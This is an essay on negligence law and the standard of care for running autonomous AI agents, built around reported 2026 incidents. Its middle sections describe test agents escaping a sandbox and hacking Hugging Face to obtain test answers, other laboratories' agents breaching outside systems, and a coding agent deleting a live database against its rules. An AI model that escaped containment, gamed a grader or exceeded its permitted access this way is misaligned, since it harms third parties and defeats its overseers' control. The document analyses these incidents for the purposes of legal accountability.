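# How courts and regulators could set a standard of reasonable care for running autonomous AI agents

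## Reasonable care and the people who run AI agents

Negligence is the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. It applies even when no statute covers the specific activity, so it already applies to running AI agents, which are software systems that act on their own to pursue a goal over many steps by using tools. An agent with a network connection can reach computers whose owners never agreed to interact with it.

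Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, mentions in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's database. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Products liability, which in some forms requires no proof of carelessness, may also apply, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. A stranger harmed by an agent will therefore probably have to show that the people behind it failed to take reasonable care, and nobody has yet defined reasonable care for running AI agents.

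### The four elements, and who decides them

The plaintiff, the injured party who sues, has to prove four things. *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), a Massachusetts model jury instruction, lists them for road accidents, where they are easiest to see. Suppose a driver glances at a phone and hits a cyclist who has stopped at a junction.

- Duty: the driver owed the cyclist care, as every driver owes it to other people on the road.
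- Breach: looking at the phone fell short of that care.
- Damage: the cyclist has a broken wrist.
- Causation: the glance is why the car hit the cyclist.

The claim fails if any one of these elements is missing. If the brakes had failed without warning, and the car would have hit the cyclist even if the driver had been watching the road, the glance was still careless but the driver owes nothing for it. The plaintiff has to prove each element by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that it is more likely than not. Under the Massachusetts instruction, an accident alone does not automatically mean negligence. That will matter with agents, because when one breaks into a stranger's server, it is natural to assume that somebody was careless.

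The judge decides whether a duty exists, because that is a question of law. The jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant breached that duty, and a judge may take the question away from them only when no rational view of the evidence could support a finding of negligence. California's standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), gives jurors three elements instead of four, omitting duty because the judge decides it.

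Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of this general kind, matters both when a judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care and when a jury decides whether the defendant was careless. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), quoted by the Judicial Council of California, the state's supreme court explained that the judge considers whether a whole category of conduct is likely enough to cause that sort of harm, while the jury considers whether injury was likely enough to make this defendant's conduct careless. A judge who decided duty on the detailed facts of the case would be doing the jury's job. For agents, a judge might rule that anyone who connects one to the internet owes care to the owners of the machines it can reach. The jury would still decide whether a particular company should have cut the connection at two in the morning, when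 the first odd log entries appeared.

In principle the judge also formulates the standard of care that the jury applies. In practice, according to the California authorities, courts in most cases have fixed nothing more precise than the conduct of a reasonably prudent person in like circumstances. The jury gets nearly the whole problem. (England has all but given up juries in negligence cases, so there a single judge decides everything and gives written reasons, which later courts can read.)

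### The hayrick

The classic authority on what "reasonable" means is an English case about a haystack, *Vaughan v. Menlove*, decided in 1837. Menlove had built a hayrick near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that belonged to Vaughan. Badly stacked hay ferments and heats up, and the rick's condition led people to discuss whether it would catch fire. Opinions differed, but Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He did make a chimney through the hay to let the heat out, but the rick burst into flames, "in spite, or perhaps in consequence" of it, in the words of the law report. The fire spread to his own barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

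The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to act with the reasonable caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have been asked whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence".

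The court refused. Chief Justice Tindal's objection was that people's judgment varies without limit, so a rule tied to each defendant's own best effort would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" and hence no rule at all. The jury should look instead for the caution that "a man of ordinary prudence would observe". Lawyers call this an objective standard. (Tindal did not think he was inventing anything. In his account the prudent man had always been the measure for people looking after borrowed goods, and juries had always managed to apply it.)

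Sincerity is no defence for someone running an agent. A company that honestly believes its test network has no route to the outside world can still be in breach if a careful company would have checked. The standard also protects defendants, because one who took the care a prudent person would have taken is not negligent, however bad the outcome.

Some smaller details of the case also apply to AI agents. The jury judges the defendant's conduct by an objective standard but still takes account of what he had been told, and Justice Park thought the five weeks of warnings left no reason to disturb the verdict "unless it were to increase the damages". A jury would see ignored alerts from a monitoring system in much the same way. Another judge, who shared the plaintiff's name, Vaughan, took the remark about chancing it as a sign that Menlove had his insurance in mind. Much of the risk Menlove took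 fell on his neighbour. The chimney also shows that taking a precaution does not establish reasonable care if the precaution was a poor one.

### Agents, operators, developers and users

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, defines AI agents as systems that can independently plan and carry out a sequence of actions for a user without continuous human supervision. A language model only produces output, so an agent also needs software around the model, called scaffolding, which turns some of that output into commands, such as opening a web page or running a program, and carries them out. The scaffolding then feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next command. This loop can repeat many times with nobody watching.

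AI agents differ from older automation in that nobody specifies their steps in advance. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an early OpenAI agent that bought $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card, though nothing in its instructions warranted a purchase.

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running, gives it access and can stop it. An operator has a handful of things to adjust:

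- the goal, including anything the agent must not do in pursuit of it;
- the credentials, meaning the passwords, access keys and payment cards the agent can use;
- the network reach, which can be nothing at all, a short list of approved machines, or the whole internet;
- the monitoring, by people or by other software, and how quickly anyone sees the results;
- the means of stopping the agent, and who has them to hand.

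The agent that bought the eggs needed a card and a way to reach a shop. Without the card, it could at most have filled a basket. An operator can apply controls such as withholding the card without understanding what goes on inside the model, so the opacity of modern AI may matter less in court than one would expect. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2025) argues from a retired judge's perspective that the inquiry is about human failures, and that a court can conduct it without decoding every internal computation. That seems right for breach. Causation may be harder, because showing that a missing control would have prevented the harm can involve predicting what the agent would have done instead.

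The developer is the organisation that trained the model or built the agent, and the user is the person whose task the agent is doing. The operator, developer and user can be three separate parties, as when an accountant (user) asks a bookkeeping service (operator) to chase some invoices, and the service runs its agent on a model from an AI laboratory (developer). One party can also fill all three roles, as when a laboratory runs its own model on its own research, which Ramakrishnan calls internal deployment. The laboratory alone is then responsible for the settings.

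Between the extremes, control depends on how the developer released the model. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can watch for suspicious use, restrict what customers do and cut them off, so it shares the power to stop an agent with whoever started it. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download has no such power afterwards. The word "operator" can also be confusing. Anthropic uses it for businesses that build on its models, which is narrower than the sense used here, and the OpenAI product that bought the eggs was called "Operator".

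MacKenzie would judge developers, users and the organisations that deploy agents each by the ordinary test, on what they knew and could have done, and let the court divide fault among them. This can be hard to apply because of what Interface calls the "many hands" problem. So many firms contribute to one agent that a victim may struggle to show whose act or omission caused the harm. US procedure eases this problem somewhat. The litigator Elizabeth Och (2026) explains in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs need not identify a single responsible party at the start. They can sue every plausible defendant and use discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents, to find out who controlled what.

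### Why a new practice is hard to judge

Most jurors have driven or ridden in cars all their lives, so they have a good sense of what careful drivers do. Hardly anyone has that sense about AI agents, and operators have not run them long enough to develop common practices. The record of accidents is short, and because the models change so quickly, last year's record is weak evidence about this year's risk. Och points out that courts often resolve cases years after the events, and will have to work out what was reasonable when both the technology and the industry's practices were different.

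Because an agent picks its own steps, Interface argues, the harms it causes may often be unforeseeable, and so not obviously avoidable by taking more care. Och's broader account describes the doctrine better. On that account, the issue is often whether reasonable people should have anticipated the category of risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular outcome. Menlove, for example, could have anticipated a fire without knowing which night his rick would burn. This doesn't settle how much an operator should spend guarding against a category of harm whose size nobody can estimate well.

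The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars whose "Restatements" of the law carry weight with courts. In October 2024 its council approved a project on AI, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The people named on the project page include sitting judges and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mark Geistfeld, who is drafting the project with Ramakrishnan, said at the launch that it would be a set of principles and not a Restatement because there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw" to restate. His remarks are reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The institute was still discussing a draft in June 2026. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so an intrusion that only costs a company money may fall outside it.

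Meanwhile a court has to build the standard from what Och describes as a patchwork of sources. It can use the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a missing precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. It can look at custom, although judges have been willing to find a whole industry careless ever since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios. Published technical standards list precautions that specialists thought worth taking, and expert witnesses can explain what a competent operator would have done and what the logs mean. If a safety statute already required the precaution, violating the statute may itself count as breach. When a regulator keeps bringing cases over the same failing, other companies have notice that the regulator thinks it unreasonable. Och also includes companies' own policies, which companies tend to forget. A plaintiff can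 present an aspirational promise about AI safety as a standard the company set for itself and failed to meet.

### How a standard hardens

A jury's verdict binds only the parties to that case. Jurors usually give no reasons, and another jury could reach the opposite verdict on identical facts. A large verdict frightens insurers and other defendants, but it has almost no force as precedent.

An appellate ruling binds the lower courts in its jurisdiction. But negligence is mostly state law, so Texas courts don't have to follow a California ruling. A statute applies to everyone it covers at once, including people who have never been involved in a lawsuit.

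Settlements bind only those who sign them, and they often end a lawsuit before any court has ruled on what care required. In January 2026 news broke that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle five suits over harm to teenagers from chatbots, as Ramakrishnan notes. A federal trial judge had already refused to dismiss the claim in one of the five. Other courts can consider that order but need not follow it, and no jury will now decide whether the companies were careless. But if settlements keep coming on similar terms, lawyers will start to base their advice on them and insurers will start to base their prices on them, so companies will be following a standard that no court has set.

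If an appellate court lays down a clear rule early, the rule may fit later cases badly. The U.S. Supreme Court laid down such a rule for railway crossings in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), saying that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle. The Court decided *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* seven years later. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had stopped his truck, looked, and listened. A line of boxcars blocked his view and he heard no bell or whistle, so he drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts applied *Goodman* and threw out his claim without letting the jury decide, because he had not got out to look.

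Justice Cardozo, writing for the court, objected that drivers hardly ever get out at a crossing, and that doing so is often useless and sometimes dangerous. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in the half minute it takes to walk back and start the truck. Courts do declare standards of conduct, Cardozo wrote, but they take them "from the facts of life", and they need to be more cautious when there is "no background of experience" behind a standard. The court limited *Goodman* and sent the case back, holding that a jury should judge Pokora's conduct.

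Courts could make the same mistake with agents. A court might hold that a human must approve every outside connection an agent makes, then discover that the approvers, facing thousands of requests a day, approve them all. *Pokora* is a good reason to leave such questions to juries until operators have established practices to judge by. The drawback is inconsistency, and Och expects a lot of it, with courts in different states reaching different answers and plaintiffs filing wherever they are most likely to win.

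## What happened in the 2026 agent intrusions and who has sued

The "background of experience" that Cardozo wanted is starting to build up for AI agents. Most of it comes from a few months of 2026, when agents run by four AI laboratories got into outsiders' computers. The best documented case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Two lawsuits over that intrusion are now before a court in San Francisco.

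### Two and a half days in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including one it never meant to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct route to the internet. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had access to the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, the agents escaped through this service using previously unknown flaws.

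The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 searched online for solutions and inferred that Hugging Face might host some. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and used them as a starting point to get into the company's own servers. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but METR (2026), a research nonprofit that reviewed the incident with another group, Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had been communicating over an improvised message board. According to one of the two lawsuits, about 700 agents joined the attack.

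Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the whole campaign at about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took complete control of at least one, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face also found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with tests of this kind.

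Much of this was unnecessary even for cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in many cases the agents already had the answer they needed, but had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the agents found their answers.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected it with its own monitoring, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who the attacker was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual account activity inside its own research network. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, staff who looked into that activity found Hugging Face credentials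 among the agents' files, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

### Six weeks of warnings

The weeks before the attack matter more to the question of breach of duty than the attack itself. By May 26, agents in OpenAI's training runs had used the package service to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the hacking test, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

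On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the package service down. An investigation found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. That may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. About six weeks passed between the first sighting and the July escape. OpenAI concedes in its report, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

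In OpenAI's defense, the July team fixed the flaws it had found, and the agents escaped through a different one. The tests also have a safety purpose, since a laboratory must measure how well a model can hack to know what safeguards the model needs. But foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm. After July 5, OpenAI knew that its agents could take over the package service, and it could easily have expected them to try again by another route.

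The report also describes precautions that OpenAI had available but did not use. Its commercial products include surrounding software and standing instructions to the model that discourage harmful actions. When OpenAI added these to the hacking test afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary. The company had left out both filters that block hacking and instructions against harmful actions. The filters would have defeated the purpose of a hacking test, but an instruction to leave other people's computers alone would not obviously have done so.

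Monitoring is another weak point. The models write out their reasoning as they work, and during the attack on Hugging Face one agent described it as "arguably unauthorized". A monitor reading this text as it appeared could have raised the alarm on the first day. OpenAI says it is now using much more computing power for such monitors. It also initially cut these research systems off from all outside networks. American courts generally won't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. But plaintiffs can often use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant denies it.

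All this depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. Its lawyers were closely involved in the response, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The public information about the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI and the outside advisers it hired to check its findings. The damaging admissions are probably reliable, since OpenAI had no reason to invent them. But OpenAI may have left other warnings out of the report, and a plaintiff would use discovery to look for them.

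### Other laboratories, and a deleted database

Anthropic's incidents involved a simpler mistake. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models gained access to the production systems of three organisations during security tests. By September the company had disclosed four such incidents, which it reviewed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the targets were real. A negligence lawyer would look first at the network connection, because an operator can test whether a sandbox is closed before starting an agent, without understanding how the model reasons.

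Meta and Google have confirmed similar intrusions. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's model had entered the systems of three companies in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). These incidents matter most for the next case, because an operator whose test agents break out in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that nobody could have anticipated it.

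The PocketOS case arose from a company's own use of a coding agent, with no testing laboratory or break-out involved. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026 it was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in a staging environment, a copy of its systems for trying out changes. According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the agent had trouble with its credentials. It came across a token for PocketOS's cloud account in a file that had nothing to do with its task, and erased a storage volume with it. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed the live customer database along with its backups.

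The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. Its token allowed it to delete live data, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. Brinsa argues that an agent's access usually determines how much damage it can do, whatever its written instructions. Monitoring would not have helped, because no human supervisor could have stepped in within nine seconds. Only a precaution already in place could have helped, whether a weaker token, a required confirmation, or backups stored elsewhere. The loss fell on PocketOS and its customers, so a dispute over it would depend largely on contracts. Someone outside those contracts who lost data in the same way could bring a negligence claim against four companies.

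### LASST v. OpenAI

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on the day OpenAI came forward that Hugging Face believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing and for the records of what the agents did.

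Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued instead on September 29, 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting. The complaint, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes in detail, relies on California's computer-crime statute. The statute forbids accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, "knowingly and without permission", and lets the computer's owner sue for damages. LASST doesn't own any of the computers involved, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private plaintiffs to challenge a business practice that breaks another law if the practice has caused them an economic loss.

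LASST says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, other groups and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI will presumably argue that explaining AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

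OpenAI admits that its agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation and that it had switched off some safeguards. It has not admitted doing anything knowingly, and in its report it calls the agents' actions "unintended". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST also points to reasoning text in which agents described their own conduct as out of scope. Whether a company can "know" something because its software wrote it down is a new question. A California statute that bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously may help LASST, but it does not obviously show that OpenAI knew. OpenAI's spokesperson called the attack "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

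The complaint, as reported, does not plead negligence. LASST seeks only court orders and its legal fees, not damages. A judge would still have to examine the May and June warnings to decide what OpenAI knew, and those findings would be useful to anyone who later sued for negligence. Even if OpenAI won because nobody there knew about the attack, it could still have been negligent in not knowing. The main order LASST requests would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The order would specify that result but leave OpenAI to choose the safeguards, so even a complete victory for LASST might do little to define reasonable care. LASST's other, broader theory is that making outsiders bear the cost of unsafe testing is itself an unfair practice. Under one test that California courts use for unfairness, a judge would weigh the usefulness of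 the practice against the harm it does.

### California v. OpenAI

State officials had been scrutinising OpenAI since the summer. Fifteen state attorneys general, most of them from Republican-led states, wrote to the company with demands summarised in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The Pennsylvania announcement wrongly says that OpenAI "released" the model, but the main model was for internal use only. The letter has no legal force as a standard of care, but it does put OpenAI on notice, and a court would look harshly on the disappearance of any relevant logs afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission has separately confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies.

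California was not among the fifteen. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of earlier escapes. OpenAI's own report supports much of this, including that staff saw some of the signs and the tests continued. The state also alleges that OpenAI's internal culture put growth ahead of safety, which OpenAI has not admitted.

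The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The August report instead says that OpenAI's own alert started the investigation, and that contact with Hugging Face then revealed the connection. This difference would matter to a court because it bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all.

The state's complaint also covers other incidents. It says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The figure is the state's account of what OpenAI said, and the incidents may vary a lot in seriousness. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the earlier cases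 listed in the complaint include ones involving the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The state also says that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. If even some of the 80-plus incidents involved outside systems and came before July, OpenAI would struggle to present the Hugging Face attack as a freak event.

California makes two claims. The first is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road or clean river water. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to end the nuisance. California courts ask whether the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and they judge unreasonableness partly by weighing the harm against the usefulness of the conduct, much as they would in a negligence case. The state's difficulty is that Hugging Face's servers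 are private property, so it has to identify a right of the public at large that the tests endangered. The number and variety of the other victims helps with this. *People v. ConAgra* (2017) also helps the state, because a California appeal court largely upheld an order making companies that had promoted lead paint pay to remove it from old houses. But those companies had known about the danger when they promoted the paint, so OpenAI's knowledge would probably be central here too.

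The state's second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is partly that OpenAI misled the public by giving assurances that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. Och warned companies about this kind of aspirational promise. A ruling on it would concern OpenAI's honesty more than its care, but companies would have to keep their safety claims in line with what their staff do.

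The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting every person misled as a violation would produce a far larger total. Court orders matter more than the fines, because a judge who orders OpenAI to abate a nuisance may have to specify how. The judge could require a closed network, live monitoring, or an automatic halt after a serious alert.

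According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the major laboratories have identified. This defence suggests that OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors, but it also implies that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem.

California's complaint, like LASST's, reportedly has no negligence claim. The omission looks deliberate, since Florida pleaded both negligence and public nuisance when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California probably left the claim out because negligence compensates people for losses, and the state mainly wants to change how OpenAI runs its tests. The choice also affects who decides the case, because California's Supreme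 Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that judges, not juries, try cases under the Unfair Competition Law. Judges explain their decisions, so a trial could produce written reasons about safeguards before any jury hears a negligence case about agents. Those reasons would not bind other courts, and the case could settle first.

Neither suit had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026, and no injured company had publicly sued OpenAI over the attack. Hugging Face still has time to sue, because the computer-crime statute that LASST relied on gives the owner of a computer three years to bring its own claim. Hugging Face could also add a negligence claim.

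## Deciding who owed care and whether the agent's autonomy is an excuse

If Hugging Face sues for negligence, OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue first that OpenAI owed it no duty of care. A judge who agrees can end the case before a jury hears about the warnings in May and June.

California law makes it easier for a plaintiff to establish a duty of care. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, the state's supreme court gave the general rule that "all persons have a duty to use ordinary care" so that their conduct does not injure others. School districts had written warm references for an administrator despite complaints of sexual misconduct, and a pupil at his next school sued them over the letters, which she had never seen. The court let her claims about the letters proceed, although she had never dealt with the districts. The owner of a server has usually never dealt with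 the company whose agent breaks into it either.

### Exceptions to the general duty

A judge can still make an exception to the general rule if public policy clearly calls for one. The considerations come from the California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap that his host knew about and had not mentioned. Alexi, a legal research service, reproduces the list from a later case:

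- how foreseeable harm to the plaintiff was;
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury;
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected with the injury;
- how much moral blame attaches to the conduct;
- the policy of preventing future harm;
- the burden that a duty would put on the defendant, and its consequences for the community;
- whether insurance for the risk exists, how common it is and what it costs.

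Most of these factors favour imposing a duty of care on someone who connects an agent to the internet. Break-ins by agents are now known to happen, server logs can record what an agent did, and insurers sell cover. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024), an essay on how existing tort rules apply to AI, already named two companies offering it. The plaintiff's weakest point is the connection between the defendant's conduct and the injury, because the agent chose its own steps and often got in with a password that someone else had left exposed. The burden of a duty also matters, because it would fall on a hobbyist with a coding assistant as well as a laboratory testing hacking skills. But the duty only requires reasonable care, which may amount to very little for the hobbyist.

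An operator might also argue that people have no general duty to control others, but this argument fits agents badly. Courts do often refuse to find a duty when a defendant is accused of failing to restrain a third person, as the court observed in *Kane v. Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co* (1979). An agent, however, is not a person in law, and the operator created the risk by starting it.

### When the victim has only lost money

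A bigger obstacle for many victims is the kind of loss they suffered. In October 2015 a well at a gas storage site above Porter Ranch, a suburb of Los Angeles, began leaking methane, and the leak lasted almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses lost their customers and sued the gas company for negligence.

They lost in 2019, even though the court had to assume that everything they alleged about the company was true. Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff usually cannot recover financial losses for negligence without also having suffered injury to person or property. Cuéllar wrote for the court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* that claims for purely financial loss create "intractable line-drawing problems". If the bakery can sue for lost sales, so can the mill that sold it flour, and perhaps the mill's haulier. The rule applies even when the loss is foreseeable,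 as it is when a bakery's suburb empties. Public Justice's *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* quotes the court's suggestion that the legislature might be able to design something better.

The main exception covers defendants who have a special relationship with the plaintiff. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary botched a will, and the woman who should have inherited recovered her loss from him. The first consideration the California Supreme Court listed was "the extent to which the transaction was intended to affect the plaintiff", and the will was intended to benefit her. An agent that ends up in a stranger's server is not carrying out a transaction for the stranger's benefit.

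So a great deal depends on whether a break-in damages property, and an agent's break-in usually causes no physical damage. Much of Hugging Face's cost was presumably staff time spent working out what the agents had done and securing its systems again. Hugging Face would argue that intruders who run code on 41 machines have damaged those machines, and that the staff time followed from the damage. The nearest California authority is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a trespass case about a former employee who had sent mass emails to Intel's staff. The state's supreme court rejected Intel's claim because the emails neither damaged its computers nor impaired their functioning. The court did not count the hours that employees lost to the emails. An intrusion that forces a company to take servers offline looks much more like impairment. Copying a private code repository is harder to classify as damage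 or impairment, because the original stays in place.

It is also uncertain whether people could claim for deleted data. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeal court decided that a lost database was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy. If courts took the same view in negligence, a stranger who lost data the way PocketOS did might have no claim for it. By contrast, the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts the destruction of data as damage, though only for individuals and only for data they did not use professionally.

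Victims further from the machine have weaker claims. If an agent takes a hosting company offline, the shops whose websites it hosts are in the position of the Porter Ranch businesses. A negligence claim by LASST for the dozens of staff hours it says it spent responding to the July attack would almost certainly fail. English courts draw much the same line. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered for the metal that spoiled in its furnace, including the lost profit on it, but not for the melts it could not start while the power was off.

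California's computer-crime statute avoids the problem for computer owners by letting them recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything. But they must prove that the defendant acted knowingly.

### Foreseeability, three times over

A plaintiff may have to show foreseeability at three points in the same case. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article about injuries caused by autonomous agents, explains how American courts treat each one.

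To decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care, the judge considers whether that kind of conduct foreseeably endangers people like the plaintiff. States vary a lot in their approach: courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty decision and left it to juries, while New York judges look closely at the facts of each case. Under *Cabral*, California judges are supposed to decide duty for categories of conduct.

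To decide whether there was a breach, the jury considers how likely and how serious the harm would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand. The exact injury need not have been predictable. In an example Abungu borrows, two friends get equally drunk and drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they took the same risks.

The rule of proximate cause limits which consequences of a careless act a defendant is liable for. The jury considers whether the harm was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant created. A plaintiff who has proved carelessness can still lose if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. Courts can find harm foreseeable even when the chain of events is unusual. In one old railway case, a collision sent an engine around a circular track until it crashed again and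 hurt a passenger, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable.

Suppose an operator leaves a gap in a test network, and an agent gets out and corrupts a hospital's scheduling system. A patient's operation is delayed and the patient dies. A judge could easily find that the operator owed a duty to the owners of outside computers, and a jury could easily find that leaving the gap was careless. It is much harder to decide whether a death in hospital is the same general kind of harm as a computer intrusion, and different juries might well disagree.

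### How generally to describe the harm

The answer at each point depends on how specifically the events are described. OpenAI could say that in July 2026 hundreds of agents looking for the answers to a test coordinated over an improvised message board and used strangers' leaked passwords to enter a company that might have had those answers, which nobody would have predicted. Hugging Face could say more generally that agents OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out and hacked someone.

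Lior argues that if an agent pursues something its makers did not intend, courts should describe the harm in general terms when deciding whether it was foreseeable. AI companies know that agents can do this and sell the technology anyway, so in her view they should not escape liability because the particular failure was new. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise concludes that a defendant need only have been able to foresee the category of harm. As evidence that even catastrophe is foreseeable, Lior cites the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes the whole planet for materials. If a thought experiment like that is enough, every harm from every AI is foreseeable, and the test can no longer distinguish one case from another.

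The American Law Institute's Third Restatement is a better guide. It limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, so a court would look at what the missing precaution was meant to prevent. A closed network keeps agents away from outsiders' machines, whatever the agents' reason for going there. The description should therefore include an agent getting out and entering someone else's computer, and can leave out the message board and the test answers. An operator who forgets to set a spending limit has created a risk of unwanted purchases. If the agent orders a ladder and the courier drops it on someone's foot, the operator should not be liable for the injury.

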